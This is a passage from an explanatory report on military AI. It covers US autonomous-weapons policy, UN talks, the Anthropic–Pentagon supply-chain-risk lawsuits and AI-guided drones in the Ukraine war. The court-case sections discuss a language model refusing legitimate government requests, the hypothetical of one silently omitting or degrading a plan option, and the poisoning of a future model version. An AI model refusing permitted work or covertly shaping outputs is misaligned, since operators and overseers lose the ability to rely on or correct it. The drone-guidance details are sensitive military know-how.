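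A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the 2023 text. That deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added a strategic argument. American forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly overhead, and an ally might withdraw both after an accident on its territory. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing one. Hegseth leaves this risk out of his comparison, though it should matter even to someone who cares only about winning.

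Congress may turn parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill from June that repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. A board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive these requirements once they became law. The bill was still pending in the autumn.

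### Pledges on nuclear launch

Rival powers have come closest to agreeing on limits to military AI where nuclear weapons are concerned. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. In May 2024 an American official invited China and Russia to make the same pledge. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join the 2022 pledge or the Biden-Xi statement.

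The statement by Biden and Xi doesn't provide for inspections or penalties, or define control. It was also easy to make, since no leader wants to give up the power to launch, and Biden had only two months left in office. China had suspended arms-control talks with the United States that July, which left no obvious place to work out the details. Neither government seems to have withdrawn the pledge. Its main value may be that each government has told both its own military and the other government what it won't accept.

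The pledges also cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet VRYAN program would have complied with them, because it only gave warnings. An AI system that warns a president of incoming missiles and recommends a response within six minutes would also comply, because the president still makes the decision. The Senate's bill would give the American pledge the force of law by forbidding the US military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but it wouldn't govern the warnings that leaders act on.

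### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews reports that the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding text was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

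The result falls well short of what most countries want. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. A majority is enough to pass a resolution there, but the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the General Assembly's resolution on these weapons in 2024, and the United States joined the opponents in 2025.

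American governments have long argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, like any other weapon, and that better sensors and software could reduce civilian deaths. They have preferred voluntary standards to a treaty. The argument about precision is worth considering, because if an autonomous interceptor or anti-radar missile hits the wrong target less often than a frightened crew does, banning it would lead to more deaths. But that requires evidence for each weapon, so the argument can't justify rejecting all rules.

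Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and argues that each state should decide what form human control should take. It insists that talks stay within the convention, where it has a veto. China has backed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 definition describes a weapon that kills indiscriminately, that nobody can stop once it starts, and that learns in ways its makers don't expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would rule out little that anyone plans to build.

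Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law requires people to judge whether a target is military and whether an attack would harm too many civilians, and that people can't judge this if they don't know what the weapon will attack. They also argue that it is wrong to let software choose which people die, and that rules are easier to agree on before every army owns the weapons. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate from its draft text.

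The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has the most specific proposal. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that directly target people. It would restrict the rest by limiting the kinds of target, how long and over what area they operate, and their use near civilians. Directive 3000.09 also requires limits on time and place, though the US commander sets them. The main disagreements are about the two bans and whether outsiders should have a say.

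I find the case for banning unpredictable weapons strong, partly because commanders don't want them either. Verification is the weak point of any treaty. Inspections could in theory assure each side that the other is complying, but an inspector can't easily tell whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, and its owner can change that with a software update after the inspector leaves.

The 163 states could also negotiate without the convention's consensus rule, as other states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. That treaty put pressure even on countries that stayed out. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states announced that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.

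### Rules for weapons, few for plans

Suppose the staff at the strait uses Agent Network to choose a campaign plan, compile the list of targets and reorder it every hour. An officer approves each strike, and the missiles hit only the approved targets. None of the weapons is autonomous, so the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 don't apply. The Department of Defense explicitly excludes from the directive autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, as well as cyber operations and unarmed vehicles. An instrument agreed in Geneva would probably not apply either, because the experts' mandate there covers lethal autonomous weapons. If no nuclear weapons are involved, the pledges on nuclear launch don't apply.

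The staff would still have to obey the law of war and its own rules of engagement. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI would also apply. One is that AI systems should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for them. This suits a program that recognises tanks much better than a language model that drafts both supply plans and target lists. The six responsible-AI tenets also cover planning software, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, told NPR that they are only a memo, not a formal instruction.

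This gap exists partly because investigators can date and locate a missile launch, while planning is spread across drafts, queries and conversations. A rule broad enough to cover every program that influences a plan might also cover a spreadsheet of fuel supplies. Still, at least one legislator sees the problem. Gallego asks in his letter how the Pentagon will prevent friendly fire that results from an AI system's targeting recommendations.

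The Senate's bill goes furthest. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill doesn't explain what that means. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of two hundred strikes might meet the requirement. A more useful rule for planning software could require staff to record which alternatives the system rejected, who read them, and how often a commander changed the plan.

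## A court case: who decides what a military AI model may be used for

Few official rules cover software for planning wars, but a supplier can write its own limits into a contract, as Anthropic did for its model Claude. The Pentagon objected to two of those limits, and the dispute went to two federal courts, which ruled in opposite directions in August and September 2026.

The court papers are useful beyond the legal questions because both sides had to state on record what the military wanted from a language model, how much control its maker kept after delivery, and what happened when the maker refused a request. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

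### The two restrictions

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a condition of all the department's AI contracts.

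"Any lawful use" can include a weapon that selects its own targets, if the weapon passes the Pentagon's reviews. The Pentagon can rewrite the policy behind those reviews, so a supplier that accepts the phrase also accepts future versions of the policy.

Anthropic's ban was also narrower than the publicity suggested. If "lethal autonomous warfare" means autonomous weapons, as most accounts assume, the ban would still have allowed Claude to draft campaign plans and rank targets, as long as people ordered the attacks.

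Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, Hegseth said he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed a model that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

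Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The principle behind this is serious, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander who builds a plan around a piece of software needs to know that it will do whatever the law allows. If five suppliers each had a different list of forbidden uses, headquarters staff would have to keep track of what each model refuses to do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) accepts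 that a company may decline the government's business but objects to one that supplies critical AI while keeping control over lawful uses.

Michael's examples came mostly from missile defence. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) reports his scenario of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an automatic response in space would carry little risk. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said he wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

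These are good examples of the need for speed, but Anthropic says it never opposed them. The two sides disagree about a conversation in December 2025, which Albergotti (2026) describes in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, using sources from each side. Officials say that when Michael described incoming missiles, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft contract had allowed missile defence. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected to be called in real time before any exception to a red line. If the spokesman is right, the practical dispute was about other weapons, such as armed drone swarms, where the case for removing the human is weaker.

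### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude wasn't good enough. Amodei told Michael that the company's training and testing had not shown it to be safe for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. Few people would call it a veto when a manufacturer warns a customer that a part will crack under load, and a manufacturer that knew this would normally have to give the warning.

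Anthropic's objection to surveillance would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. The company thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. The reliability argument about weapons should weaken as models improve, but Lin's order doesn't include an error rate that would show how much Claude needed to improve. Anthropic's position on weapons also rested on more than reliability, since the company told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

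The Pentagon could buy from another supplier, which weakens the claim that Anthropic has a veto. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that when Lin first suspended the government's measures in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if the chain of command was the concern. But switching takes months when software is embedded in classified systems, and a supplier that is hard to replace has more influence over its customer than the contract alone gives it.

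### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Either designation would let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to sue twice because the law requires the two kinds of designation to be challenged in different courts.

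| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
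| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal procurement in general |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Most of the difference between the rulings comes from "adversary" and "subvert" in one column and "any person" and "manipulate" in the other.

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that definition for covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued about them for months.

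She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of a "master class in arrogance". In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin could not reconcile this email with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces.

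The procedure was poor as well. Hegseth announced the result before anyone had written the risk assessment. Regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it. Anthropic had no chance to answer the memo's claims beforehand, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected some of them.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it can't, because a deployed copy of Claude is static. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also accepted that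 Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other opaque AI model, so its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

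### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, as section 4713 uses the word, when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited the word to hostile acts. The majority replied that the law is about what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. The judges accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under the narrower statute.

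The majority relied on the model's refusals. Claude had more than once declined government users' requests, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage". In Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he calls the idea of constrained models shutting down during important operations "deeply sobering". Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who should weigh that danger against the danger of too few constraints.

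Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, like the words before it. Under a broader reading, she warned, any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith would have to give in to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The National Law Review has since offered the example of a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the case of a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection.

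The two rulings on the statutes can both be right, because the statutes differ. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism led to the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit saw "no causal connection" and blamed the failed contract talks.

Each view has some evidence. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the Pentagon's case because it made the designation depend on a contract term and came two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the press had already covered the dispute for weeks, and losing one supplier doesn't explain a ban that reached the housing finance regulator and contractors' private business. Lin's view fits that wider ban better, although the majority's fits the removal of Claude from military systems, which was all it had to rule on.

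### What a refusal means for tools and agents

The Pentagon's complaint about Claude shows how a language model differs from a tool like a map. Even when the model only answers questions, its training affects which ones it will answer.

The dispute involved three kinds of control that people often confused: the contract, training and live control. The contract set out what the Pentagon had promised not to do, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see how the military used Claude. Training can make a model refuse a task, even one the contract allows. Live control, such as a remote off switch, did not exist. Lin emphasised that the policy for Claude Gov was purely contractual, while Katsas emphasised that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training.

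The best-documented refusals occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The incident shows that a model can decline legitimate work because it lacks information about who is asking and why. A public health laboratory's questions about a pathogen may look much like a terrorist's. The incident is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat, because Claude Gov was a different model with different training.

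A refusal matters more when the system acts by itself. Suppose the staff at the strait asks a planning tool for three courses of action and it declines to draft the one that involves striking the harbour. The officers can see that a plan is missing and draft it themselves or use another model. If an agent controls the interceptors and declines to fire, the staff may not notice until the missile lands. Katsas's phrase "fail to engage" describes this second case. The Pentagon's fear of refusals is therefore most reasonable for the kind of system that Anthropic said Claude should not run.

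An open refusal is easy to detect, so a headquarters would worry more about a model that silently left out the harbour option or drafted it badly. The officers might then never know that the model's training had shaped the plan. The court papers contain no evidence that Claude did this, but Michael's memo did raise the possibility of "hidden biases".

Anthropic argued that Claude was too unreliable to select targets alone, so a person should stay in charge of the weapon. The Pentagon treated the same unreliability as a reason to distrust the supplier. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

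Testing helps with either problem, but only up to a point. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one proper order in 2,000. A thousand test prompts would miss the fault about 61% of the time, and a campaign that sent 10,000 orders would have about five wrongly refused. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000, testers would need about 6,000 realistic prompts with no refusals. The same calculation applies to a model that picks the wrong target once in 2,000 attempts, though each of those errors kills someone who should have lived.

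Changing the contract would not remove this uncertainty. A model whose maker has accepted "any lawful use" can still refuse when its maker didn't intend it to, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests from the public and that training may carry over to military use. The Pentagon could avoid unwanted refusals by asking for a model trained to refuse nothing, but that would also remove the check on illegal orders that some writers on civil-military relations want AI to keep.

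### Michael's remarks in November

On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his reasoning that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that most of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons. If they can't use Claude for what the department needs, he said, "they're a risk to our supply chain".

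In his March memo, he feared that Anthropic would interfere with a model the military was using. In November he described a different danger, a supplier that won't sell what the customer wants. This is much easier to prove and, under the D.C. Circuit's reading, may be enough. It is also closer to an ordinary commercial disagreement.

Michael's list of forbidden uses is longer than the one in the court record. By early 2026 Anthropic had reduced its demands to two, and neither was a ban on battle management or on all weapons development. Michael may have meant the terms that other customers sign, which are stricter. If the Pentagon's contractors use Claude under those terms, his complaint has some merit, even though Anthropic had offered the department itself less strict terms.

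Michael also said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". It had still used the model in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. A Pentagon official told Albergotti at the time that Elon Musk's xAI was "already on board" with classified use of its Grok model, and that other leading developers were close to an agreement. OpenAI and Google had not yet commented. The official had an interest in making Anthropic look isolated, but OpenAI did announce a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

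OpenAI's agreement reportedly came with a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked in March and became part of the court record, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his judgment needs independent support.

| Supplier | What the company accepted or kept |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most lawful uses, but contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
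| OpenAI | A deal with the Pentagon that reportedly included a safety layer |
| xAI | Classified use of Grok, with no objection on record from the company in February |
| Google | Not yet public in February, when officials described other developers as close to a deal |

Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it restrained nobody because it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. A safety layer that did block requests would put OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic, since OpenAI could then also make a defence system fail to engage. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" covers any developer that trains or builds restrictions into its product, so the two companies were treated differently because of what each agreed to sign.

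Because the military has several suppliers, one company's refusal delays it more than it limits it. Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It told Lin that the government's measures might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but investors valued it at almost $2 trillion in November. A smaller company that depends on defence contracts would probably have signed. The military would find it much harder to work around a refusal by all the leading developers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities, but their employers did not join it.

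### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. It complained that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, Foretek notes in a later article. The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek.

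The court does not seem to have decided on the request by early December. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that this one probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The court will be interpreting a procurement law, whichever side wins. Neither lawsuit raised the question of whether Claude can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck, or whether a company should have a say in how armies use its products. The record firmly establishes a few facts, because the government conceded or did not challenge them: Anthropic could not switch Claude off, the Pentagon tested each model before use, and the company offered to leave. The record is much less reliable on motives, since each side wrote its emails and statements with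 an audience in mind. It also covers only one company under one administration, in a dispute that became personal early on. A cabinet that wanted the same powers but disliked publicity might have ended the contract quietly, and nobody outside the Pentagon would have learned what it had asked for.

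## Observation: autonomous weapons in use

Emil Michael's best examples of attacks too fast for a person to respond to came from missile defence, which armed forces automated decades before language models existed. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has protected American warships since 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last two kilometres to the ship in under seven seconds, so a crew that had to approve each burst would usually be too late. Aegis, which links a warship's radars to its longer-range missiles, can also fire automatically at anything that meets criteria the crew set earlier.

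Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed. Identifying threats is harder for the Patriot, a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. According to the Russian magazine Expert, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile and the battery's crew fired. Ten days later, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

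People were in the loop for the Tornado, but they had little reason to wait, because the system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for their own radar. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who studied such incidents, concluded that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they target with them. Ukraine is the best place to check this, because both armies there use drones in enormous numbers.

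### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The fullest account of the technology is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.) One of the most widely used guidance systems, the VGI-9, works like this:

1. The pilot enters a code that unlocks the guidance, so that a captured drone is less useful to the enemy, and flies towards the front by live video.
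2. If jamming drowns out the signal on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
3. The pilot searches the video for a target, picks one and switches on the lock.
4. Software steers the drone into the target. If the radio link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone carries on.

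A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to continually redraw the target's outline as the target moves.

Target-recognition software can typically lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, while the portable jammers that Russian troops use to protect valuable equipment reach only 200 to 300 metres. The pilot can therefore choose the target while the link is good, and the software guides the drone over the last 300 metres, which takes about eleven seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The software also helps when nobody is jamming, because the signal can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

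VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where Ukrainian troops believed a Russian drone crew was hiding. Jamming brought down two ordinary drones. The third, a Bumblebee, could lock onto a target and guide itself there. The Ukrainian navigator checked the building against a digital map, and the pilot switched on the lock. The drone lost contact on its way down but still hit the wall, and a second drone filmed it. Nobody knows whether the attack hurt any Russians.

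A person chose the warehouse, so the Bumblebee was only semi-autonomous in this attack.

### How much the guidance helps

CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that The Fourth Law claims a smaller gain, of two to five times, for a module that costs from $150 and adds 10–20% to the price of a drone. Even doubling the success rate would lower the cost per hit. If a $1,000 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $6,700. If a $1,200 drone hits 30% of the time, each hit costs $4,000.

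The gain depends on who would otherwise be flying. Pilots told CSIS that small-drone missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled operators manage 30–50%. A guided drone that hits 75% of the time hits less than twice as often as a veteran who manages 40%. The module may matter most for novices, who can learn to use it in a day or less. That would also ease the shortage of operators.

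The success rate also depends on where the counting starts. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 are lost before the pilot finds a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The success rate is 75% counted from lock-on and 45% counted from launch. It is rarely clear from interviews which rate people mean.

No published trial seems to have had the same pilots attack similar targets with and without the guidance. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the closest thing to a controlled test, which took place in September 2026. (Brave1 is the government's defence technology hub.) Each of seven companies had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed, which required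 two hits.

A module that hits 75% of the time would pass such a test 84% of the time, so six passes out of seven is about what one would expect from modules that accurate. A module that hits 20% of the time would pass only 10% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the guidance works on moving targets. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press had earlier complained that it handled them badly. But a test vehicle has no crew trying to hide it, and the companies knew the scenario.

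Results from the front don't separate the two kinds of drone. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that Ukraine's drone branch carried out 435,700 strike missions and hit 188,145 targets from September to November, or about 43 hits per 100 missions. That is far above 10–15%, but these units may have better pilots, and they also fly other kinds of drone.

Ukrainian units earn points for each verified strike and can exchange them for equipment, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*). This gives them a reason to document and report every hit. But a drone that has lost its link to its operator can't send back video of its own impact, so the hits for which autonomous guidance is most useful are also the hardest to verify.

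### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, out of nearly two million that it built or ordered that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that the military wanted to raise the AI-guided share of its drone purchases from 0.5% to at least half in 2025, and suggested that killing power could rise twelvefold. If AI guidance made half of the fleet hit four times as often, the whole fleet would hit 2.5 times as often, so the rest of the twelvefold increase would have to come from more drones.

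It is unclear whether Ukraine reached one half, but its use of AI guidance has grown. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance spread to small quadcopters in 2025 and, in 2026, to longer-range drones that attack supply convoys. The defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The total number of verified drone strikes grew nearly 2.5 times between January and October, so the share with AI guidance grew about fourfold if both figures count the same kind of strike. The ministry did not publish the number of AI-guided strikes at the start of the year.

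The largest figure for a single model is for the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes' reference work describes the Hornet's software as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously. If it did all three in most of these strikes, machines have already chosen thousands of targets. If it only stayed locked on a target that a person had chosen, the Hornet works like the Bumblebee but with a longer range. A Russian security source quoted in the same article said most Ukrainian drones that strike Russia follow pre-programmed routes, which would mean that people chose the targets before launch.

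Because "AI guidance" can refer to any of these, it is impossible to count how many targets machines have chosen. The weapons expert Amy McAuliffe writes in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (Salon, 2026) that there are no reliable estimates even of how many drones have some autonomous function, though reports suggest they are a small percentage of the millions used.

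### Interceptors

The strong case for autonomy in the Phalanx also applies to drones that shoot down other drones, and destroying a Shahed (the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities) by mistake is less troubling than killing a civilian. Even so, Ukraine has kept people involved. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes a test of an interceptor made by the company SkyFall. The software, which SkyFall had trained on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, spotted a decoy long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, told the software to follow it, and then pressed a button to attack.

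By June 2026, SkyFall had counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions. People still piloted almost all of the interceptions.

A competing system from the start-up MaXon automates "95%" of an interception, according to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*. The operator still selects the target and authorises the attack, which is presumably the other 5%. The percentage measures work saved, so we can infer little from it about who makes the decision.

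Overall interception rates don't reveal much about autonomy either. Ukraine's General Staff said its forces shot down 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones that Russia launched in one week that autumn, or 91%. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes that the figures don't distinguish between methods, which could include guns, jamming and piloted interceptors.

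### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, about six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station there, and one hit a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to go to the station and that its software then chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

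The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Ukrainian investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. They said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

Nearly all of this comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Even a drone that only steers by landmarks needs a camera and a computer, so the claim that the drone chose a target depends mainly on the code.

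Even if the officials are right, "guided entirely by AI" overstates the software's role. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose where to hit it. McAuliffe calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. The software chose the target only if "target" means a propane tank rather than the whole station. The drone missed, so the deaths are not evidence that it mistook people for propane tanks. People made the decision that most endangered civilians, which was to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

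McAuliffe considers another Russian drone, the V2U, more advanced. Ukrainian analysts found that it could select and attack targets without an operator after launch, and examples recovered in late 2025 no longer had external communications. Nvidia modules have also turned up in a version of the Shahed and in a cruise missile, according to Hindustan Times. The modules alone don't show how much the software decides. In some of Russia's Geran drones, which are based on the Shahed, an operator picks the target and the computer steers only the last part of the flight.

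Russian officials define human control as being able to alter a weapon, switch it off or limit what it can attack. A drone without an antenna can't receive an order to stop, so it meets this standard only if limits set before launch are enough. Ukraine's stricter rules require a person to verify the target.

### Groups and swarms

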